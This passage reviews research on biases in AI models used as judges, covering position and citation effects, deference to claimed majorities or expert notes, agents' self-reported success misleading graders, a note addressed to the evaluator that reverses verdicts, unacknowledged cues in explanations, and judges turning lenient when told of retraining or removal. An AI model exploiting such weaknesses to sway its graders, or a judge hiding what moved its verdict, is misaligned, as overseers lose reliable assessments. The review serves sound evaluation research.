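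| | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| The judge favors the cue | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| The judge avoids the cue | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |

CALM's example places the citation on the worse answer, so it can detect only a bias toward cited answers. Lukassen and colleagues tried both placements on eight decision models, with three invented citations for each of 150 questions. The typical model chose the better answer 66% of the time when neither answer had a citation. This rose to 81% when the worse answer had a citation and fell to 41% when the better answer had one.

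The judge was avoiding the answer with the citation, whatever its quality. A judge that did nothing else would score 100% in the first version and 0% in the second. A tester who ran only the first version might wrongly conclude that citations make the judge more careful. Averaging the two versions would also hide most of the problem, since the mean of 81% and 41% is 61%, only five points below the original accuracy.

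Robustness rates can mislead in the same way. If a judge tends to reject answers that contain a cue, adding the cue to the worse answer can change only verdicts that were already wrong. A judge that starts at 99% accuracy, as the typical decision model did in the sentiment test, therefore has almost no verdicts that can change and looks almost perfectly robust. When the better answer had the emotional rewrite instead, that model's accuracy fell to 42%.

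Some of that drop may not be bias. Both answers to each question in this test reach the correct result and differ mainly in clarity and coherence. Rewriting an answer in an angry or fearful tone can make it less clear, which would be a legitimate reason for the judge to reject it. Lukassen and colleagues point out that measuring how much of the effect is due to tone would require rewrites that keep clarity constant.

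Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, cite Lee and colleagues' *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025) as finding that judges penalize expressions of uncertainty. A penalty for "I'm not certain, but" does no harm when the hedged answer is wrong, but it does when a correct, cautious answer competes with a confident mistake, so a tester has to include both cases. Brown and colleagues also cite *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang and colleagues, 2025) among evidence that appeals to authority raise scores even when the prompt is designed to counteract them.

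### Agents that report their own success

When a judge assesses a software agent, the confident text often comes from the agent itself. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 runs in which agents attempted tasks on websites, phones and computers. Human annotators decided whether each run had succeeded. The researchers then gave 27 judges the last five screenshots of each run and a text record of the agent's reasoning and actions.

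The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 89.7% of the runs correctly. The most common mistake for every judge was accepting an incomplete task as a success, which accounted for two thirds of all errors. On 284 runs selected for being hard, mostly failures whose records read like successes, Opus 4.8's accuracy dropped to 69.7%, about what a judge would score by marking every run a failure.

Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's account more than on the screenshots. In their tests, removing the text record changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed 5% to 7%. For comparison, rerunning a judge on the same input with random sampling changed 6% to 9%.

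However, the text record contains both the agent's actions and its reasoning, and the actions seem to matter more. Removing only the reasoning changed 11.6% of verdicts, just 3 to 6 points more than random sampling did. Removing the whole record lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so the record helped the judges more than it misled them. These results show that judges use the agent's text, but they don't measure how much a claim of success sways them. A tester could measure that by taking failed runs that end with a claim that the task is complete and replacing only that final message with a neutral closing line.

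### Yielding to a stated opinion

The simplest way to test whether a judge yields to someone else's opinion is to tell it that most people prefer one of the answers. The claim clearly favors that answer, so it is enough to test it with the worse one. Lukassen and colleagues found that a claimed majority of 90% swayed every decision model more than one of 60%. In 2024, Ye and colleagues had found that the size of the majority made little difference to their judges.

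A harder test is to argue with the judge after it has given a verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine judges this way. The judges graded single items, for example deciding whether a prompt was unsafe or whether a language model had written a text. The researchers then replied with mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority or a made-up claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed with the verdict, and continued for up to ten turns. In another version, a second language model wrote each reply based on the conversation so far.

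The scripted replies changed between 25% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and the adaptive persuader changed between 62% and 91%. Trivial changes to the prompt, such as adding random characters, changed only 2% to 9%. The false consensus was the most effective opening. Averaged over the four scripted tactics, the first challenge changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Stability on repetition didn't predict resistance to pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% of its verdicts under trivial changes, the lowest rate of the nine judges, but 44% under sustained pressure.

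The researchers selected items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary material. They also report that most changes moved away from the correct label, but that alone doesn't show that pressure is more likely to change correct verdicts than wrong ones. If a judge is right 80% of the time and flips yes/no verdicts at random, 80% of its flips will replace a right verdict with a wrong one. To find out whether a judge can tell good objections from bad ones, a tester has to compare the share of its correct verdicts that change with the share of its wrong ones that do.

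A tester can include an earlier verdict and an objection to it in the material a decision model receives. This takes the place of a ten-turn argument, which is impossible because the model doesn't hold conversations.

### Judges that can check the facts

Brown and colleagues tested whether judges resist a false opinion when they can verify the facts themselves. The four judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to see whether an agent had completed its task. Each judge assessed a run three times without a note and three times with a note stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached a confident conclusion. The researchers took the majority verdict from each set of three. The expert's supposed conclusion was always the opposite of the judge's majority verdict without the note.

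The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, then failed the run anyway. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

The note changed 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones. Because the note always contradicted the judge, it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. Sonnet therefore changed its verdict more often when it should have, which shows some ability to weigh the note against the evidence. But if it started with 80 correct verdicts out of 100, its accuracy would still fall, because it would lose about 14 correct verdicts and gain only 6.

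In a related experiment, Sonnet reacted much more strongly to a note that asserted a problem than to one that asked it to check for the problem. The effect was largest when the note named a domain expert as its source and smallest when it named another model acting as a judge. It also grew as the wording became more certain, from "might" to "definitely". A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as neutral filler text, so the assertion itself seems to sway the judge.

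Brown and colleagues then had three models compare each judge's record with and without the note. One of the three, Opus 4.7, was also one of the four judges. The models classified 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful changes and 75% of Opus 4.7's as cases in which the judge investigated normally, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open judges more often invented evidence or stopped checking too early.

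Both Claude judges also gave in somewhat more often on runs they had investigated for longer. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that more checking doesn't help. But the correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.23), and difficulty could explain them, since harder runs would take longer to investigate and leave the judge less certain.

### Telling a judge to be agreeable

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) found in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* that instructing a judge to be more sycophantic hardly reduced its accuracy. They had two or three models debate multiple-choice questions for several rounds, and a judge then chose one of the debaters' answers. The judge's prompt had eight versions, ranging from "troublemaker", which called for independent reasoning, to "peacemaker", which put harmony ahead of accuracy. In two of the configurations they tested on CommonsenseQA, a set of commonsense questions,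 accuracy stayed at around 86% to 87% with all eight prompts.

The judge in this experiment had to pick one of the debaters' answers, so its instructions could make no difference when all the debaters agreed. When they disagreed, siding with one meant rejecting another, and an instruction to seek harmony doesn't favor either. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a judge behaves when it sees an opinion on only one side. The two judge models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, are also dated.

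Yao and colleagues found a different pattern when they measured how the judges behaved. GPT-5-mini rated how much each judge copied a debater's answer without evaluating it independently. Across debate setups, this score correlated at 0.64 with how often the judge chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available. But the rating instructions also listed putting agreement ahead of correct judgment as a sign of sycophancy, so GPT-5-mini may have given higher scores partly because the judge was wrong, which would inflate the correlation.

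### When confidence and citations are evidence

Giving weight to a confident tone, a citation or an expert's opinion isn't always a mistake. If confident answers are right more often than hedged ones, confidence is evidence of correctness, and a judge that ignored it would be throwing information away. The question is how much weight it deserves. For an expert's note, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{note} \mid \text{run succeeded})}{P(\text{note} \mid \text{run failed})}$$

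Suppose a judge's own checks make it 95% sure that a run succeeded (odds of 19 to 1), and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time then reports that the run failed. That report is four times as likely after a failure as after a success, so the odds fall to 4.75 to 1, or 83%. The judge should become less sure but keep its verdict. If it had been only 70% sure, the same report would lower its probability to 37%, and changing the verdict would be reasonable. The calculation assumes that the reviewer and the judge make their mistakes independently.

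By this standard, a judge that fails a run after confirming all 200 rows clearly defers too much, unless the reviewer is almost infallible or the task had other requirements. A smaller drop in the judge's probability could be reasonable. A tester can check whether the drop is too large only if the judge returns a probability.

The citations in CALM-style tests are invented, and some are implausible, so a judge that marks down answers containing them may be right to do so. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only real citations could show whether the decision models were biased or were sensibly penalising made-up sources. A fuller test would add both real, relevant citations and invented ones to the better and the worse answers. A judge that assesses sources should respond differently to the two kinds, whereas one that is biased against citations would mark down both.

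## Whether a restricted verdict is less biased than a written one

In the ideal comparison, one model with fixed weights would judge the same answers with the same cues in three formats: an explanation followed by a verdict, a single letter, and the probabilities of the letters. The tester would then compare how often the cues changed the verdict beyond chance in each format. If a claim about what most people prefer changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance when the model wrote an explanation and 25 in 100 when it gave only a letter, the missing explanation would have to be the cause of the difference.

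Four studies from 2026 bear on this comparison. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, ran one model with and without reasoning, but asked it about social groups instead of having it judge answers. Subramanian ran a small judge with and without reasoning and measured its accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues gave decision models and chat judges the same bias tests, so the two groups differed in both weights and format. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SystemOneBias*, compared decision models with the models they came from and restricted the output of both.

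| Comparison | Same weights? | What changes | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | Reasoning before a one-letter answer | Questions about social groups |
| Subramanian, Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | Reasoning before the verdict | Judging answers (accuracy only) |
| Lukassen and colleagues, decision models and chat judges | No | Training, request, explanation and read-out | Judging pairs of answers |
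| Li and colleagues, decision models and their base models | No | Mainly training | Tasks with images |

### Why a label can differ from the written answer

The letter that a model finds most probable as its first token need not match the verdict it would write. If $e$ stands for an explanation, the probability of a written verdict for A is

$$P_{\text{written}}(A) = \sum_e P(e \mid \text{prompt})\, P(A \mid \text{prompt}, e)$$

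The label method leaves out $e$ and uses only the first-token probabilities of "A" and "B". Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.03, "B" with probability 0.01, and another word, such as "The" or "Both", with probability 0.96. The label method then gives A a probability of 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. If 70% of the replies that begin with another word end in a verdict for B, the written verdict is B with probability 0.01 + 0.96 × 0.70 ≈ 0.68, so the two methods favor opposite answers with the same weights and prompt.

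Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite *"My Answer is C"* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) as evidence of this mismatch in chat models. They found a milder version in their own tests, where four models sometimes wrote out the text of an option when the prompt asked for its letter.

A strict prompt can remove most of the problem with the first word. Deußer and colleagues found that two open chat models put nearly all their probability on the valid codes. But an explanation can still lead the model to a different letter, so a developer who replaces written verdicts with label probabilities has to test the judge for bias again, even though the weights are the same.

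### One model with and without reasoning

Mozo Quesada and colleagues used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social groups. In one example, a short text contrasts the rich and poor parts of a neighborhood, and the question is which group uses drugs. The text gives no evidence either way, so the correct option is "Can't answer". The researchers asked every question twice and swapped the first two options the second time.

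When Qwen3.5-9B could reason before giving its letter, it changed its answer on 40% to 67% of the questions, depending on the category, compared with 18% to 27% without reasoning. In a second test, the model read two sentences about a social group and judged whether the first was more stereotypical. With reasoning, it answered yes for nearly every pair, whichever sentence came first.

Reasoning made Qwen3.5-9B more sensitive to answer order but less prone to stereotyping. The BBQ bias score is zero when a model's errors favor no group and positive when they follow the stereotype. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 7.7 to 1.5 on questions about age and from 5.5 to 3.4 on questions about religion.

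Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that reasoning causes the instability of ordinary models without decision training. Their other results don't support such a general claim. gpt-oss-20B also reasoned but changed only 2.5% to 6.4% of its answers, while Qwen3.5-0.8B answered in about three tokens and changed 38% to 73%. The setup may also have contributed to the 9B result, because over half of that model's replies were cut off at 4,096 tokens. The researchers report that the cut nearly always came after the answer, but a model that reasons at such length and then says yes to almost everything is probably not working as intended.

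Subramanian's comparison is closer to ordinary judging. Qwen3.5-4B improved greatly on JudgeBench when it could reason, and it also improved on two other benchmarks. Its accuracy rose from 67.3% to 84.7% on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can detect answers that ignore instructions, and from 72.3% to 85.0% on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers. The reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, and software cut it short and forced a verdict in 26% to 63% of cases. The reasoning version was also given each pair in only one order, so the study can't show whether its position bias changed.

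Higher accuracy could reduce the measured position bias without weakening the judge's tendency to favor one position. If reasoning helped the judge see which answer was better, fewer verdicts would change when the answers were swapped, but the same tendency would still decide the closest pairs.

Subramanian also attached a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong answer in each pair. The note reversed 2.3% of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts without reasoning and 1.1% with it, rates too low to show much of an effect from reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B would have been more informative, since the note reversed its verdict 77.3% of the time without reasoning, but the published comparison doesn't include its rate with reasoning.

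The earlier results on position bias in multiple-choice questions and on self-preference were also mixed. So although reasoning usually makes a judge more accurate, a tester can't assume that it makes the judge less biased.

### Decision models and chat judges on the same prompts

Lukassen and colleagues sent eight decision models and seven chat judges 13,251 prompts with a cue, and 972 plain prompts twice each. Nine of the twelve tests came from the CALM benchmark. The other three added fake citations and padding to the better answer, and a neutral note as a control. Every judge received the same instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. The chat judges wrote a short explanation and a verdict, while the decision models returned a probability for each answer.

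The table covers the seven tests with the largest effects and counts biases by the researchers' 5-point threshold.

| Cue | Decision models with a bias (of 8) | Their excess in points | 2026 chat judges with a bias (of 5) | Their excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone on either answer | 8 | 24 to 39 | 5 | 29 to 38 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 8 to 38 | 5 | 26 to 35 |
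| Fake citation on the worse answer | 7 | 8 to 18 | 3 | 9 to 32 |
| Answers swapped | 8 | 8 to 24 | 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 5 | 3 to 27 | 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 3 | 2 to 21 | 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding on the better answer | 3 | 2 to 14 | 5 | 10 to 19 |

Each of the other five tests found a bias in at most one decision model. They included a sentence about an assistant's favorite food and notes about an assistant's identity, such as "female" or "refugee". The identity notes changed about as many verdicts as a note saying "software engineer".

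Every decision model was biased in some of the twelve tests, from three for Solar Decide to eight for Kev 4B. Solar's count is low partly because its verdicts were noisy. It changed about one verdict in ten when the researchers repeated prompts from the preference data, which widened its confidence intervals and left seven tests unclear.

On average, the decision models showed a bias in 5.5 of the twelve tests and the 2026 chat judges in 4.0. The gap in affected verdicts is smaller. Averaged over the twelve tests, cues changed 11.5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the median decision model and 9.7 for the median 2026 chat judge.

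Order, claimed majorities and famous names influenced the decision models more than the chat judges, while the chat judges penalized padding more. Padding the better answer lowered the median chat judge's accuracy from 97% to 85%, and the median decision model's from 99% to 94%. A developer whose material includes long-winded but correct answers might therefore get less biased verdicts from a decision model.

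#### Two decision models and their base model

Perplexity Decider and Clef both start from Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the chat judges. Claimed majorities changed 6% of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, 26% of Perplexity Decider's and 27% of Clef's. All three presumably share most of what they learned in pretraining, so something in turning the chat model into a decision model made the claim more effective.

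The same comparison does not show a clear increase in position bias. Swapping the answers changed 13.9% of Clef's verdicts and 14.8% of Qwen's. Clef's excess is 14 points and Qwen's is only 6 because Qwen also changed 8.9% of its verdicts when the prompt stayed the same. If Qwen chooses almost at random on some pairs, those chance changes can hide part of its position effect. Perplexity Decider changed only about 8% of its verdicts after a swap, fewer than the model it came from. The low position bias of GPT-6.1 Sol is more convincing, because Sol repeated 98.2% of its verdicts and had an excess of only 3 points.

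The layout of the request also affects bias. Lukassen and colleagues repeated the tests with the same text divided into separate fields for the question, each answer and any added sentence. A claimed majority then changed 7% of Clef's verdicts, down from 27%, but a famous model's name changed 14%, up from 5%. The claimed majority still changed 20% of Perplexity Decider's verdicts. The weights and wording were the same in both layouts, so Clef's strong reaction to majorities can't be due to its training alone.

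#### The same prompts and hidden shifts

Cues tended to change the verdicts of both kinds of judge on the same prompts. In pairs of a decision model and a 2026 chat judge, a cue that changed one judge's verdict on a prompt also changed the other's 27% of the time on average, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. The figures for pairs of decision models were almost identical, at 26% and 10%. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges and tests, the effects of individual prompts on the two kinds of judge had a correlation of 0.95.

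This fits the idea that many biases arise while the network processes the answers, before it produces any output, but faulty test material would produce the same pattern. For example, an emotional rewrite that garbles an explanation should change most judges' verdicts, whatever the verdict format. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgments of the same items could distinguish between these explanations.

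Some effects appeared in the probabilities but not in the labels. Repeating a prompt moved the median decision model's probability by only 0.003. On 19% to 24% of prompts, tone, citations, order and claimed majorities each moved it by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. They changed the verdict about as often. The shifts in probability matter to a developer who uses the probability as a score. Good calibration did not prevent these effects. Across the eight models, calibration error was only weakly related to average excess, and the direction of the relationship differed between the two datasets.

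#### What the decision models gain, and the limits of the comparison

Most of the decision models are cheaper and faster than the chat judges, as well as more consistent when a judgment is repeated. The median 2026 chat judge cost 37 times as much as the median decision model and took six times as long, mostly because it wrote an explanation. A thousand judgments cost about 4 cents with Jev and $7.28 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On plain prompts from the preference data, the decision models chose the better answer 65% to 78% of the time, compared with 72% to 80% for the 2026 chat judges.

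The difference in bias between the two groups could have come from the further training, the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way software reads out the verdict, and Lukassen and colleagues can't tell which. Asking the chat judges only for a label might also have changed their biases. All the tests were pairwise, so they don't show how decision models behave in pointwise grading.

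### What decision training changes

Li and colleagues remove some of these differences by also restricting the ordinary models. They compared seven open decision models with the five ordinary models they came from. They made the ordinary models answer without reasoning and read their label probabilities directly. Most of the 5,323 tasks involved something other than judging answers, such as choosing the next click on a web page, finding defects in products or rating the quality of images, though some asked which of two answers or images people preferred.

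In this setting, decision training mostly reduced bias. Reordering the options changed 24.2% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, but only 11.3% for Clef and 4.8% for d3, both of which start from Qwen3.8-27B. Six of the seven decision models were less sensitive to order than their base models, and all seven were less sensitive to new option labels and irrelevant background text.

The researchers then added a wrong conclusion to the prompt and attributed it to a user, an earlier system or a tool. In response, Qwen3.8-27B abandoned 47.1% of its correct answers and Clef abandoned 19.3%. Claimed majorities, by contrast, swayed Clef far more than Qwen.

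Whether the model wrote an explanation could account for both results. Qwen wrote one in the majority test and resisted, but had to answer directly in the image tasks and often gave in. Clef wrote no explanation in either. If this is right, decision training makes a model with a restricted verdict more resistant to other people's opinions, but not as resistant as the same base model with a written explanation. This is only an inference, because the tasks, cues and measures all differed between the studies. A simple test would be to have Qwen3.8-27B judge the 1,756 majority prompts of Lukassen and colleagues again, answering with only a letter.

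The decision models' greater resistance also meant that they gained less from correct added conclusions, by an average of 8.6 percentage points. When the added conclusion was wrong, they lost 18.6 points less than the base models. By these averages, the base models' greater deference would help overall only if the outside conclusions were right more than about 68% of the time. Decision training seems partly to reduce how much the model relies on any added opinion, right or wrong.

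The source of the opinion mattered too. Wrong conclusions from an earlier system changed 13.4% of the decision models' correct answers to wrong ones, and wrong conclusions from a user changed 17.2%. The figure was 20.9% when the user stated the opinion strongly, and 29.1% when the opinion came from a tool.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognize the added claims as false, by giving them false descriptions of images and asking about each claim separately. The decision models rejected 86.5% of the claims, but they got 26.4% of the actual tasks wrong on the same set of images when the prompt included the false description. Telling them to examine the image first lowered the error rate to 20.0%. Models can therefore defer to a false statement without writing anything.

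Not every kind of decision training improves stability. Nimble-9B changed 13% to 25% of its BBQ answers when the options changed places, a modest improvement over the 18% to 27% for its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning. Mozo Quesada and colleagues present the result as a large improvement, but they compare it with the base model's 40% to 67% with reasoning. In the 4B family, the decision model was slightly less stable than its base, changing 20% to 30% of its answers compared with 14% to 28%.

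Training can also preserve an existing tendency or create a new one. In another test, models judged whether a person in a dilemma had done the right thing, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared their answers with labels from annotators of higher and lower socioeconomic status. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B agreed with the lower-status labels 8.7 percentage points more often than with the higher-status ones. The gap for Nimble-9B was 9.0 points, so it seems to have inherited the tendency from Qwen. Qwen3.5-4B had almost no leaning, but Tev1-4B, which was trained from it, favored the lower-status labels by 7.9 points.

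Decision models also vary widely in ordinary judging. Subramanian had both the decision models and the chat judges answer without explanations. When the answers swapped places, the strongest decision models changed 7.7% to 12.9% of their JudgeBench verdicts, compared with 38.6% for Kev-4B. The note to the evaluator reversed at most 4.7% of correct verdicts for five decision models, but 16.7% to 49.0% for the other nine. Here, too, a small model with decision training was less affected by added text than one without it. The note reversed 32.2% of correct verdicts for Kev-4B and 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary chat model of the same size.

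All the models were less accurate when the wrong answer was longer and more elaborate. Jev's accuracy fell by 12.9 points, GPT-5.6's by 11.3, and the other decision models' by 15.0 to 33.1.

### Whether a decision model favors its base model's text

Lukassen and colleagues left out self-preference because decision models write no answers, so their results don't show whether Perplexity Decider and Clef favor text from Qwen3.8-27B.

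In the test that came closest, Lukassen and colleagues labeled the worse answer with the name of a strong model, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.5, and the better answer with the name of an old one, such as Llama-2-7B. Beyond chance, the names changed 15 in 100 of Kev 4B's verdicts and 21 in 100 of Tev1 4B's, but only 1 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's. None of the names was Qwen, and the labels did not match the answers' real authors. The result shows that some decision models favor answers credited to a model with a better reputation, which is different from favoring familiar text.

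To test whether judges favor their base model, a tester could pair each answer from Qwen3.8-27B with one from another model family and give the same pairs to different judges. Suppose Perplexity Decider and Clef give the Qwen answers an average winning probability of 0.58, while decision models from other families give them 0.52. The difference of 0.06 would suggest favoritism.

Of the eight decision models in the October study, only Solar Decide has a known base from outside the Qwen family. Jev-Omni, based on Google's Gemma 4, and d1-3B, based on Liquid AI's LFM2.5-VL-3B, could also serve as judges from outside that family.

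It would also help to run Qwen3.8-27B itself on the same pairs, once with an explanation and once with only a letter. If it favored its own answers by 10 points in both formats and the decision models favored Qwen's answers by 6 points, training would have weakened the preference and the format would have made no difference.

### Biases that the format adds

A restricted verdict depends on a list of allowed answers, and the details of that list can influence the result.

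When both answers had exactly the same probability, Tev1, D1 and Solar always returned "A", the first option. This happened in 414 of Tev1's 15,195 requests. Counting these ties as real verdicts would inflate the model's measured preference for the first option, so Lukassen and colleagues excluded them.

A decision model may follow an option's name instead of its definition. According to Lukassen and colleagues, Rafe and Das (2026) found that attaching the names "yes" and "no" to the opposite definitions changed at least half of Jev's answers. Mozo Quesada and colleagues labeled the options "poor", "rich" and "unknown" instead of A, B and C, and an open model called Laya chose the same option text as before on only 77.8% of the questions. Jev did so on 99.8%, so it can follow definitions when the names don't contradict them.

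Yes/no questions matter for pass/fail grading. In the test with two sentences, Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared how well each model identified the stereotypical sentence when it came first and when it came second. The probability differed by 0.14 for Jev and 0.46 for Tev1-4B. A leaning toward "yes" or "no" produces such a difference even in a model with no preference for either position. The developer of the model Von designed it so that the order of options can't affect its choices, and none of its BBQ answers changed with the order. Its yes/no answers still differed by 0.15 because the two sentences were part of the material, not options.

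**Rating scales.** Gao and colleagues found that decision models tend to use only some of the steps on a scale. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that additional training in that study raised the share of the scale in use from 47% to 86%, so the format alone doesn't force a model to avoid some steps. Grades also depend on the numbers attached to the steps. Li and colleagues kept the same five descriptions of image quality but replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with others, such as 10 to 50 or −2 to 2. The average grade moved by about 0.12 steps for decision models and 0.34 for ordinary models with restricted output, so decision training again reduced a bias without removing it.

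**An option to abstain** can hide a preference. Jev chose "Can't answer" on 99.5% of the BBQ questions where the text gave too little information, so its answers looked almost free of stereotypes, but its probabilities were less neutral. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave 0.64 to abstaining, 0.36 to the judge and 0.00 to the cook. A pairwise judge that is allowed to declare a tie could hide a preference in the same way, so a tester should compare the probabilities of the two answers even when the verdict is a tie.

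## Whether a judge's explanation reveals what moved its verdict

When a judge returns only a label or a probability, its user has no explanation to check. How much this matters depends on whether explanations usually name the cue that changed the verdict. If they do, the user can spot the affected verdicts and discard them. If they usually cite something else, such as clarity, the user gets no warning and may trust the verdict more than they would trust a label alone.

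### Counting the explanations that name the cue

To test whether a judge's explanations reveal what moved its verdicts, researchers insert a cue, keep the cases in which the verdict changes, and count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue. For example, if a label saying that an expert wrote answer B changes 30 of 100 verdicts, and 3 of those 30 explanations mention the expert, the acknowledgment rate is 3/30, or 10%.

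At that rate, an explanation that doesn't mention the expert is almost no reassurance. If the other 70 explanations don't mention the label either, 97 explanations omit it, and the label moved 27 of those verdicts. That is 28%, compared with the 30% risk the user would have estimated before reading any explanation.

The tester should divide only by the number of verdicts that changed, because in the other cases the judge may have had no influence to disclose. *CRoS* (2026), which applies the method to question answering, counts only questions that a model answered correctly without a hint and then got wrong in the way the hint suggested. Changes due to chance also inflate the denominator. If chance accounts for 6 of the 30 changes, the rate could be as high as 3/24, or 12.5%. With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for 3 in 30 runs from about 2% to 27%.

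The rate also depends on what counts as a mention. When the cue is a Stanford professor's opinion, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) counts any reference to a professor, academic authority or Stanford as a mention. Under this rule, a passing remark about the professor counts the same as an admission of relying on that opinion. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models that received hints, two ways of classifying the same texts gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

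### Labels for an answer's source and date

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave two now-outdated judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, false information about who wrote each answer and when. The judges compared 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum (ELI5) and 100 pairs of short stories (LitBench). The prompt attributed each text to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, or dated it to 1950 or 2025. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the texts in the same order but the labels swapped the second time.

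GPT-4o picked the first Reddit explanation 72% of the time when the label dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were reversed, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 points. On the stories, the date labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 4. Source labels shifted choices by 3 to 22 points, with humans favored over language models and language models over unknown sources. None of the judges' explanations for their choices mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

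The study defines the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but its figures are net differences, which give only the minimum number of flips. If 35 of 100 verdicts moved toward the newer date and 5 toward the older one, the shift would be 30 points even though 40 verdicts had changed. Across all labels, judges and datasets, at least 180 verdicts changed with no acknowledgment, so the true acknowledgment rate was probably below about 2%. This bound is rough because the same pairs recur under several labels.

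Some of the shifts may be defensible, since a scientific explanation from 1950 could well be out of date. But if a judge gave weight to the date for that reason, its explanation should have included it.

The judge had to choose an answer before giving its reason, so the reason could not have affected the choice. Dropping the reason would have left the verdicts just as biased and removed no information about the labels. The result doesn't show what happens when a judge explains itself before choosing.

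Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the test with six older judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Acknowledgment was again close to zero in most cases. The main exceptions were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, which often mentioned certain labels on the Reddit questions. The table shows some of Qwen3-235B's results.

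| Label | Shift on Reddit explanations (points) | Explanations that mention the label | Shift on stories (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Human or language model | 7 | 2% | 25 | 0% |
| Author's age | 17 | 0% | 20 | 0% |
| Author's ethnicity | −3 | 46% | 5 | 4% |

The date had about the same effect on both kinds of text, but the judge rarely mentioned it when comparing stories. Checking how often it mentioned the date on factual questions would therefore have been misleading about its behavior on fiction. Nearly half of the explanations mentioned ethnicity, although it hardly shifted the verdicts overall, so a mention doesn't prove that the label mattered. These percentages cover all explanations, not just those for changed verdicts, so the 57% isn't comparable with the 10% in the worked example.

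### Telling a judge what its scores will lead to

A cue can also concern the consequences of the verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses included harmless answers, refusals, subtly harmful or misleading answers, and openly harmful ones. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

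In the neutral condition, the system prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant. Each of the other three prompts added a consequence for the model under evaluation: retraining for low scores, permanent removal for low scores, or deployment to millions of users for high scores. The researchers expected the first two to make judges more lenient and the third to make them stricter, since a lenient verdict could then expose the public to an unsafe model.

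They report that judges became more lenient or did not change in 58 of 72 combinations of judge, dataset, response type and condition, but the detailed results show 56. Judges were more lenient in 46, unchanged in 10 and stricter in 16. The largest change was in the deployment condition, where DeepSeek-R1 flagged 23.3% of subtly harmful responses, down from 33.1%.

Gupta and colleagues call the leniency under deployment a paradox and suggest that training has taught judges to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. The evidence for this is thin, because 12 of the 24 deployment results were more lenient, 8 were stricter and 4 were unchanged. The leniency also depended on the dataset. Across the three conditions, 30 of 36 results on HarmBench were more lenient and 3 were stricter, but on WildGuard 16 were more lenient and 13 were stricter.

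The overall leniency is less certain than the published significance test implies, for two reasons. The test treats the 72 results as independent, but the three conditions share one neutral run, so if the judge happened to be strict in that run, all three would look lenient. The study also has no control prompt with an equally prominent but irrelevant notice, so the judges may have reacted to the extra text instead of the consequences.

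To check whether DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the influence, the researchers searched it for words and phrases such as "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users" and "consequence". They report no matches in 4,560 judgments and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't detect this bias.

However, a count of zero is suspicious because the list also includes "production" and "permanently", which would probably appear by chance in thousands of texts about chemicals, crime and other harms. The search may have missed some or all of the reasoning. Even if it worked, it covered only one judge and could have missed paraphrases.

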